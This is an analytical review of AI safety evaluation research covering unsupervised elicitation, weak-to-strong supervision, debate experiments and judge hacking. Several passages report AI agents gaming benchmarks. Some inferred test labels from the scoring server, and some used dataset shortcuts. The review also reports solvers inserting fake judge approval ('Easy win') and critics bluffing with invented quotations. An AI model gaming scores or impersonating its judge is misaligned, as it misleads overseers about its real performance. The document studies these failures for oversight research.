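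Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens to CCS and similar methods when this condition fails. They argue that the usual evaluation datasets are too convenient, because no other feature is more prominent to the model than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. They took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a fictional character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model. On a collection of political statements, nearly all the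 methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues warn that standard preference datasets would probably make such methods look better than they are, and the chat testbed consists of preference data. They didn't test any weak-to-strong methods, though. The 0.93 method might lose less than the methods they did test, because the weak labels give it some guidance that CCS alone lacks.

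The EM posterior method, with a PGR of 0.78, takes a different approach and tries to work out which weak labels are wrong:

1. The strong model, before any training, compares each pair of replies under several differently worded prompts and in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six estimates of how strongly it prefers one reply.
2. For each pair, the program records the average of these estimates, how much they vary, how confident the weak supervisor is, and whether the two models agree.
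3. From these features, it estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about that particular pair.
4. It combines this estimate with the strong model's preference, using Bayes' rule, to obtain a corrected probability for each label.
5. The student trains on the corrected labels. The program then repeats the correction with the trained student's predictions, and goes through this cycle twice.

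Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak label is B, and the supervisor picks B 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The corrected probability for A is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so the method changes the label to A. If the strong model had given A only 55%, the corrected probability would be 34% and the label would stay B. The method can correct labels only where the untrained strong model already has a clear preference, and the corrections help only if that preference is usually right.

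### Transfer to other tasks and to a larger model

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods from the chat testbed on maths and code. They tuned the numerical settings for the new data but did not add or remove any components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which are much poorer on code than on maths. This description fits the EM posterior method.

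These results are fairly good evidence that the best method has some general value, because a trick that worked only on chat preferences would not have closed almost the whole gap on maths. But on code, the method closed only about half as much of the gap as on the other two testbeds. Every test used the same strong and weak models, so the transfer tests could not show whether the method depended on those models.

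A trial on a much larger model was less successful. Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences for helpful replies and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the EM posterior method. A different method scored 0.93, and the trial provides no evidence about it.

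Wen and colleagues trace the failure to step 1. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, like the 55% in the example above. They suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B. They did not let the model reason before it answered, or measure the probability it assigned to the replies themselves.

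This explanation is plausible, and a better way of questioning the model might make the method work. The explanation is also compatible with overfitting, because the agents' method works when a one-word choice is informative, which was true for the small Qwen model on the chat testbed but not in the new setting. Wen and colleagues observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they worked with. Because the single trial changed the model, the dataset and the training system at once, it can't show how much each contributed.

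Selecting ideas by how well they work on small models can also discard good ones. The agents had little success with reinforcement learning or with teaching a model through examples in its prompt, but Wen and colleagues think more capable models might do better with both.

### Shortcuts in the data and in the scoring

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic reports detecting and disqualifying these entries. On maths, one agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct, so it dropped the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose the most common answer. This probably worked because correct solutions all reach the same answer, while incorrect ones reach different answers.

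On code, an agent grouped the programs by the language model that had written them and identified which groups contained more correct programs. Wen and colleagues had used several models to keep style from distorting the results, but this made a program's source a new clue to whether it was correct. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which is a sensible way to check code but bypassed both the supervisor and the student.

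Other shortcuts exploited the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process, which compounded the inflation from choosing the best of many variants. Agents also inferred test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, one corrected answer raises PGR by 0.005, which is visible if the server reports three decimal places. The agents used this trick on the five answers they were least sure of.

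Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions helped little unless the limit was very strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit does little to stop agents from exploiting patterns in the data, because an agent can group programs by author without any feedback and then needs only a handful of scores to learn which groups are mostly correct. Inferring individual labels is harder under a limit, since it takes roughly one submission per label, but an agent can save those submissions for the questions where they matter most.

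Adding noise to the scores, as the reusable holdout does, would make individual labels harder to infer. It would not stop methods from exploiting the most frequent answer or the authorship of programs, because methods that use these patterns do score well on held-out questions. Having a separate evaluator keep the held-out data isolated from the agents, as in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), would not be enough either if the training data contains the same patterns.

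### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the patterns

Wen and colleagues included out-of-distribution tests in all three testbeds. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on these tests. This is the study's most important result for detecting overfitting, because researchers commonly treat success on such tests as evidence that a method has learned something general.

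An out-of-distribution test exposes a trick only if the new data lack the pattern the trick relies on. In the coding testbed, the two test sets differed in problem difficulty, but language models had written the programs in both. Suppose four models each wrote a quarter of the programs, and 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their programs were correct. An agent that can tell which model wrote a program labels every program from the better two models correct and the rest incorrect. It is right 70% of the time. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, the agent's PGR is 0.5, even though it has learned nothing from the supervisor.

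Harder problems would normally lower all four success rates, but the researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so half the programs in the harder set are still correct. The trick works there too as long as the better models remain better, so the harder set did not expose it. A balanced set of programs by a single unfamiliar model would have exposed it, because the same agent could only have guessed, and its PGR would have been −0.5.

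The maths problems in the out-of-distribution set came from a different source, yet the most frequent answer was apparently still a good guide. This pattern arises from having several attempted solutions to each problem and depends little on who set the problem. It would not help a supervisor checking one long proof.

Burns and colleagues' balanced datasets are a milder case of the same problem. Researchers can vary the features they suspect of causing trouble, but none of the researchers on the automated study had predicted the agents' shortcuts, and the agents found new shortcuts when the researchers patched the testbeds.

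Even a simple method can exploit the quirks of one dataset. Wen and colleagues worried that the agents might accumulate tricks that suited only one dataset, so they tracked the complexity of the methods. Complexity rose at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising. The descriptions in Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiment were too short to encode many quirks of individual test questions, but an instruction as short as "choose the most common answer" can exploit a pattern that runs through the whole dataset.

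The chat result is more reliable than these examples might suggest. Wen and colleagues chose the chat testbed for the search because it was the most resistant to shortcuts, and its out-of-distribution test used entirely different datasets. They report no pattern in the chat data like the ones in maths and code. But both chat test sets contributed to the score that guided the search, so the agents were also selecting for methods that did well on the out-of-distribution test. The 0.93 method's transfer to maths and code is better evidence for it than its score on that test, because the agents developed it without feedback from maths or code.

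## Results that depend on an artificial gap between judge and expert

Experimenters can put a judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text, choosing questions outside a human judge's knowledge, or handicapping a model judge. The judge then needs a particular kind of help, such as a look at the hidden text. A protocol that supplies it will raise the judge's accuracy, even if the judge gets no better at checking arguments.

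### Hidden text in the QuALITY debates

Much of the early work on debate used the story questions from QuALITY. These questions suit debate experiments because people can usually answer them after reading the story but can do little better than guess without it. Judges in the experiments chose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) created the gap by limiting the judges' time. Freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. The judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story, the excerpts and the arguments for both answers. In comparison rounds, they had the same time with the story and excerpts, or with the story alone. On the half of the questions whose wrong answers met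 both the study's criteria for plausibility, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone and 73.3% with the excerpts added. Adding the arguments as well lowered it slightly, to 71.7%.

The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which might explain why they didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per decision. The judges still did no better than with the story and excerpts alone.

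*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not let judges read the story. The 19 participants, most of whom had experience of competitive debating, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation verified by the software. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points. With GPT-4 as the debater, the two protocols did about equally well.

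In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters throughout. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments per turn, and a preference model chose the most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. Khan and colleagues tuned the debaters' prompts to win debates without using the correct answers, which avoided the most direct way of fitting a protocol to the ground truth. Debate clearly beat consultancy with both human and model judges.

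| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | 73.3% (excerpts only) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | up to 5 minutes | 74.8% (excerpts only) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
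| Khan and colleagues, human judges | quotations only | 78% (consultancy), 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | quotations only | 54% (consultancy), 48% (no help) | 76% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to show why debate began to work in 2023. Longer exchanges and better debaters may well have contributed, but the comparison condition also changed. In Parrish and colleagues' work, the judges without debate already had the relevant excerpts and some time with the story. In the later experiments, they had either no supporting information or a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

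### Debate as evidence retrieval

A judge who can't see the story but can trust the quotations can easily reach the right answer, because the debater defending it quotes the passage that settles the question. The judge has to understand the passage but can ignore the argument around it.

Debate can outperform consultancy even when the judge cannot assess arguments at all. Suppose that 70% of the questions have a decisive passage, that a debater defending the right answer always quotes it, and that the judge guesses whenever no such passage appears. With debate, the judge is right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time. With consultancy, the judge is also right 85% of the time when the consultant defends the right answer, but only 50% of the time when the consultant defends the wrong answer, because that consultant leaves the passage out. If consultants defend right and wrong answers equally often,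 overall accuracy is (85 + 50)/2 = 67.5%, which is 17.5 points lower than with debate.

Some evidence suggests that the real experiments worked partly in this way. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, the excerpts helped but the arguments did not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites further tests by Khan and colleagues, in which judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Extra rounds of debate did not help either, so the judges gained little from seeing the debaters rebut each other.

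This explanation fits the results of Michael and colleagues less well. They excluded questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle. Their consultants also quoted more new text than their debaters (402 characters per round against 362) and revealed more of the story (5.8% on average against 3.5%). Judges still did worse with consultants, so the amount of quoted text can't explain debate's advantage.

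The choice of passages may still explain much of debate's advantage. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent solves this problem by quoting what the consultant would have left out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that, even without a quotation, a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it. This second benefit could carry over to problems that no quotation can settle, but the accuracy figures don't separate it from the first.

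A team that tuned its protocol in this setting could easily overfit to the gap, for instance by making debaters search the story more thoroughly. That would not help a judge who has all the relevant facts but can't follow a proof.

### Debate without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same material. The last task combined text with images, which the judge could also see. They used four models as judges and compared debate with the judge's own direct answers:

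| Judge | Debate with hidden text | Debate without hidden text (text-only tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | no better than answering alone | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | better | worse |

Judges who read the article themselves did better than judges using any protocol, so debate conveyed only some of the article's information. On the image task, debate and direct answers did not differ significantly. The two middle judges are the most informative about scalable oversight, since they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow a debate. When no text was hidden from them, only one of the two gained significantly from debate (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons.

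Debate also beat consultancy on the text-only tasks without hidden text, but that comparison favors debate because half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates without hidden text in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. Twelve of these were logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The judge could not check the reasoning, whereas in a hidden-text task a verified quotation might have settled the question.

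Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models more to answer questions directly than to judge debates. Some training in judging might have produced better results. The experiment also used debaters that were prompted, not trained, so it doesn't show how well debate would work as a training method.

The models in all these experiments are several generations old, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. The effect of hidden text depends less on the model's generation, because a passage that settles a question will settle it whichever model quotes it.

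More recent work has moved away from hidden text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model plays two roles, solving difficult mathematics problems in one and criticising the solutions in the other. A weaker model judges, and it sees the whole problem and everything the two sides write to each other. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the validation problems. The model under training starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes the judge, so the gap is a difference in mathematical ability. Training with debate raised the model's peak accuracy by about 2 points over training against the judge alone. This figure measures the quality of the solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the judge accuracies above, but it shows some benefit from debate when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

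Kenton and colleagues also summarise two other 2026 studies. Gould and colleagues found that rounds of criticism improve accuracy, but that optimising the critic adds little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hiding the text from the judge nearly guarantees this advantage, since a critic who has read the story can recognise the right answer and the judge usually can't. On a hard research problem, the critic may not have it.

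### Questions that people can already answer

An experiment can also go wrong because the supposed non-experts know things the model doesn't. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people who could chat with a model beat the model alone by 9 points on MMLU exam questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggest that part of this gain probably came from participants answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

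The length of the conversations suggests that cross-examining the model was not the main source of participants' success. If it had been, longer conversations should have led to correct answers more often. In the 2025 version of the paper, however, Recchia and colleagues report that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

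This evidence is indirect, because harder questions probably take longer and produce more mistakes whatever strategy people use. The pattern also didn't appear on the QuALITY questions, where people using the model had outscored it by 10 points. The strategy can therefore explain the results on the exam questions at most, and Recchia and colleagues claim only that it likely contributed.

It is easy to work out how this strategy performs as models improve. Suppose people answer a share k of the questions themselves and get a fraction h of those right. They accept the model's answer to the rest. If the model's accuracy is m on both groups of questions, the team's accuracy is

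team = k·h + (1 − k)·m

and its gain over the model alone is k·(h − m). Take a person who answers 30% of the questions and is right on 90% of those:

- With a model that is 66% accurate, as Bowman and colleagues' was on MMLU, the team scores 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.66 = 73.2%, or 7.2 points more than the model.
- With a model that is 95% accurate, the team scores 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 93.5%, or 1.5 points less than the model.

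The person does the same thing in both cases and never catches a mistake in an answer they could not have given themselves. The gain comes from a difference in knowledge that shrinks as models learn more. The gain becomes a loss once the model is more accurate than the person on the questions the person chooses to answer.

### Two experiments with less help from prior knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mostly surgery) and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Each question had two possible answers.

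In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, both before and after talking to an older OpenAI model. Recchia and colleagues picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three out of four right. Participants also received advice based on strategies that participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had found useful, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicts itself.

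People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answers.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, which resembles a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. When the model's own answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but it concerns the cases where oversight matters most.

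They also read 72 conversations in which a participant had answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had gotten the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In 20 others, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. So some participants did check the model successfully, but mostly in ways that would fail against a model whose false answers are consistent.

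The second experiment gave participants more time and outside sources. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also saw a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written.

The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so better suggestions might have helped more.

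In both groups, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the experiment, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have found support for one of GPT-4's claims and taken it as support for the whole answer.

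A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also scored 73%. The group was too small to give a precise figure, but the result suggests that web access had removed most of the intended gap. Two members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment.

These experiments make it more plausible that prior knowledge produced some of the earlier gain, since the gain disappeared when people knew little about the subject. But the models, participants and question format also changed, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of prior knowledge. Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to the simple protocols they tried. As a check, future studies could, with little extra work, compare each protocol with plain deference to the model and report accuracy separately for the questions the model gets wrong.

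### Weakened models

Researchers may also handicap a model because their task is too easy for it. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used debate to train Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. Kenton and colleagues observe that this model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (fewer than 600 words), and they describe the limit as artificial weakening.

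They are inferring the motive, and a short limit also reduces the compute needed for training. Whatever the reason, the limit could affect the result. A model that runs out of space may skip steps or stop before it reaches an answer. These mistakes differ from those of a model that doesn't understand the problem. Training can correct some of the mistakes caused by the limit by teaching the model to be brief. A judge can reward this without following the mathematics, since it is easy to see whether a solution reaches an answer.

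Wells and colleagues found that debate training made the solutions more accurate, although the critic also learned to mislead the judge. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of a small budget. Testing the same models with a much larger budget, both before and after training, would help to answer this. If the improvement disappeared with the larger budget, it depended on the budget being small.

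Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by using harder questions, on which the model still had much to learn. But they limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, since the judge favoured longer text. They acknowledge that the limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw clearly. Both studies restricted what a model could write, so anyone who wants to apply either result should check whether it holds under a different limit.

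### Planted and natural errors

Some tasks need wrong answers as well as right ones, and the easiest way to get them is to alter right answers. For PrOntoQA, a logic task in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, a program takes a correct chain of reasoning and reverses statements in it by replacing "is" with "is not" or vice versa. The wrong answers in GSM8KQA, another task in the study, are natural errors. A language model wrote 32 programs for each school mathematics problem, and Kenton and colleagues took the wrong answer from one that gave the wrong result.

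Finding the two kinds of error takes different skills. A critic can find a reversed statement by comparing each line with the facts given in the puzzle, without knowing how to solve the puzzle or even what the conclusion should be. A natural error may come from misreading the question, and every later step can then be consistent with the misreading, so the line-by-line check would miss it.

If a team trains or selects critics on planted errors, it will favour critics that are good at finding the traces planting leaves. For example, reversing a statement makes it contradict the statements around it. People who plant errors may also choose places where they know an error would matter, which makes the error easier to explain to a judge. Testing the critics on more planted errors would not reveal the problem, because those errors contain the same traces.

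Natural errors can be hard to find even for a model that can solve the task. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, although they could write a correct one. If planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, testing on them would exaggerate how much a critic can help. A fair test would use mistakes that models made while trying to get the answer right, and report those results separately from results on planted errors.

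### The case for artificial gaps

Experimenters have good reason to create gaps on purpose, because a natural difference in ability makes it hard to tell why a judge succeeds. For example, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges evaluated debates better, but Recchia and colleagues point out that these judges may simply have known more of the answers.

Hiding a fictional story from the judge largely removes this uncertainty. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so whatever the judge knew at the end came almost entirely from the debate. Khan and colleagues similarly checked for prior knowledge by asking their judges to answer without any help.

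The hidden story also preserves the ground truth, since people who have read it can agree on the correct answer. Planted errors have the same advantage, because whoever planted the error knows where it is. Someone has to find natural errors first, and any that nobody finds are missing from the test.

Some real gaps do consist of missing information. An AI system may have read a million lines of code, or every paper on a disease, when its supervisor has time for only a few pages. Selecting the right pages would then be a large part of good oversight. Michael and colleagues make a similar argument about scientific questions, where the source material is also too long for a debate. Kenton and colleagues note that the tool for verifying quotations is the weak point of the analogy. A supervisor can confirm that a sentence appears in a file, but there may be no comparable way to confirm a claim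 about what an experiment means.

Artificial gaps are most useful when researchers vary them. Kenton and colleagues prepared two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one, only the debaters see an expert's explanation of the correct answer; in the other, nobody does. A team could tune its protocol on the first version, then test it on different questions from the second. If the improvement appeared only when the debaters had the explanation, the team would have made them better at passing on the expert's reasoning, but the judge would still need help with questions no expert has explained.

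## Training and testing against the same judge

Judge hacking is easy to miss when researchers use the same judge to train a model and to measure its progress. The judge's scores rise whether the model gets better at the task, at winning approval for wrong answers, or both.

### How judge error inflates a score

The score a judge gives an answer has two parts:

score = q + e

Suppose the judge's score s is the sum of an answer's true quality q and the judge's error e. Suppose also that, across the answers a model might give, q and e are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance. Answers that score s then have an average quality of s/2 and an average error of s/2. Selecting answers for high scores therefore increases error as much as quality, on average.

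The judge used for the selection cannot reveal this, because it gives the full score s. A second judge can reveal some of it. If its errors are as large as the first judge's and have correlation r with them, its average score for the selected answers is

s/2 + r·s/2

Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, and q and e each have a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50.

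| Measured by | Average gain |
| --- | --- |
| The judge used for selection | 2.50 |
| A second judge, r = 0.8 | 2.25 |
| A second judge, r = 0.4 | 1.75 |
| A second judge, r = 0 | 1.25 |
| True quality | 1.25 |

A team whose second judge has r = 0.8 would still measure 90% of the gain and might conclude that the method works, even though half of the gain is error. The two judges' scores differ by only (1 − r) times the error, so the team would have to multiply the difference of 0.25 by five to find the true error of 1.25.

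A larger test set does not help here, because a judge that favours long answers favours them on every question.

In the model, true quality always rises with selection. In practice it can fall if the answers that please the judge most tend to be worse, so that q and e are negatively related. The correlation r may also change during training, so a value measured on ordinary answers may not apply to answers a model has learned to produce for one judge.

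### Debate training with a fixed judge

In their 2026 experiment on debate training, Kenton and colleagues could observe judge error directly because they used mathematics problems with known answers and kept those answers out of the training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an unchanging judge.

In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward is the share of favourable votes. In debate, the judge also sees a critique of the solution, and the critic's reward is one minus the solver's. A separate run, rewarded by a program that checks the final answer, provides the ceiling.

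Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the ground truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

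Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. At first the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. Later it accepts 68 correct and 25 incorrect solutions. The solver's average reward rises from 70% to 93% with no change in its accuracy, while the MCC falls to 0.25. The judge's accuracy falls only from 80% to 73%, so it would be a less sensitive warning of the decline.

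A falling MCC alone doesn't prove hacking, because a solver's remaining mistakes may get harder to spot as it improves. But in the baseline, the solver's accuracy also fell after an early peak while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. One solution to a counting problem included imagined comments from the judge and the phrase "Easy win", and the judge accepted its wrong answer. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

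With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than peak accuracy, because a team without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The peak was also higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the baseline. The ceiling was 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. Since an answer checker produced these figures, the judge's errors cannot have inflated them, but they have other weaknesses:

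- The ceiling comes from a single run. If it were one point higher, the recovered share would be 37%, and if it were one point lower, 57%.
- Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to find each run's peak, then took the accuracy from the same validation data. This probably raises all three figures slightly.
- They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent evidence.

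However, they pooled all four debate runs, which had different word limits or prompts, rather than reporting only the best one.

The experiment also shows why testing on new questions is a poor defence against judge hacking. The model earned much more reward on its training problems than on unseen ones when the answer checker scored it, but the difference was much smaller with the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors recur across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. A solver that has learned to impersonate the judge can do so on any problem, so its reward from the same judge would be just as inflated on new problems.

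### Word limits for the critic

Debate also rewards the critic for exploiting the judge, and here the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed when they did not limit the length of the critic's visible text. They therefore limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding the limit. The critic could still reason at any length in private.

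A word limit can be defended as a general rule, because every judge has limited attention and earlier debates with human judges had length limits too. The exact number also seems to matter little, since the runs with 50, 100 and 150 words had similar training curves and peaks. If only 100 words had worked, there would be more reason to suspect that the limit suited one particular set-up.

But the limit also looks like a patch for one judge's bias towards length. It came out of trials with that judge, and it applies to the critic's text but not to the solver's first solution. The critic also influenced the judge in other ways, using bold type, capitals and emphatic claims that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. The limit can also cut short the explanation of a subtle error,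 so a judge that could follow long arguments might do worse with it than without it.

Some length limit is probably sensible for any judge, but nobody has shown that this range would suit a judge from another model family. A simple way to check is to give several judges brief and padded versions of the same critiques. A judge that rates the padded versions as more convincing needs a length limit. For other judges, the team could train with a much looser limit and see whether accuracy holds.

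The benefit of a rebuttal from the solver did depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, adding a rebuttal improved both the MCC and the solver's accuracy. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no advantage. A team that chose the number of turns by testing only with the normal judge would have dropped a turn that helped the weaker one.

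The critic also behaved differently with the weakened judge, relying mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. The rebuttal also became more aggressive, even as the judge's decisions improved.

Kenton and colleagues tried several other approaches against the same normal judge. Comparing two solutions side by side made hacking faster, and requiring numbered steps lowered the peak. Debates that allowed draws, and debates with a critic that did not train, did no better than the baseline. Debate with a word limit was therefore selected from several approaches, all tried against one judge.

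### Better solutions from a worse judge

In a 2026 experiment on easier mathematics problems, Wells and colleagues saw the solver improve while the judge got worse. The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the Qwen model that solved the problems and wrote the critiques. The solver's accuracy on held-out questions rose during training and ended between the accuracy from training against the judge alone and that from training with correct answers. But this result comes from a single random seed, and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline's.

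Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution, even correct ones, in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the protocol, where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and then condemn it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same trend appeared more gradually when the Qwen model itself was the judge.

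These results are compatible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic has led the judge to accept only 10% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right just 28% of the time (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.99). But a correct solution is still ten times as likely to receive a reward as an incorrect one, so the solver learns to produce correct solutions. Learning may be slow because most attempts receive no reward.

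Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they prompted the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the team intends to use. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the debate, so they can tolerate a dishonest critic as long as the solver improves. A team that wanted to rely on the judge's verdicts after training could not tolerate one. The solver in the example also improves only because the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. If the critic learned to get both rejected equally often, the reward would carry no information about correctness, and a team without an answer key would have trouble noticing.

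The two experiments had conflicting results on whether debate reduces judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues used a stronger judge, harder problems and word limits designed to restrain the critic, any of which could explain the difference.

### Selecting answers without training

Training runs are expensive, so some researchers study optimisation with best-of-N, which means generating many answers and choosing the one that scores best. In the study mentioned earlier, Gould and colleagues on Arcadia Alignment's scalable oversight team applied best-of-N to each turn of a debate separately.

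For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them all. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" served as the score. The team could then calculate what would happen if a player drew n candidates and kept the best. With N candidates ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the one at rank k is

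(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The same pool can therefore show the effects of both weak and strong selection.

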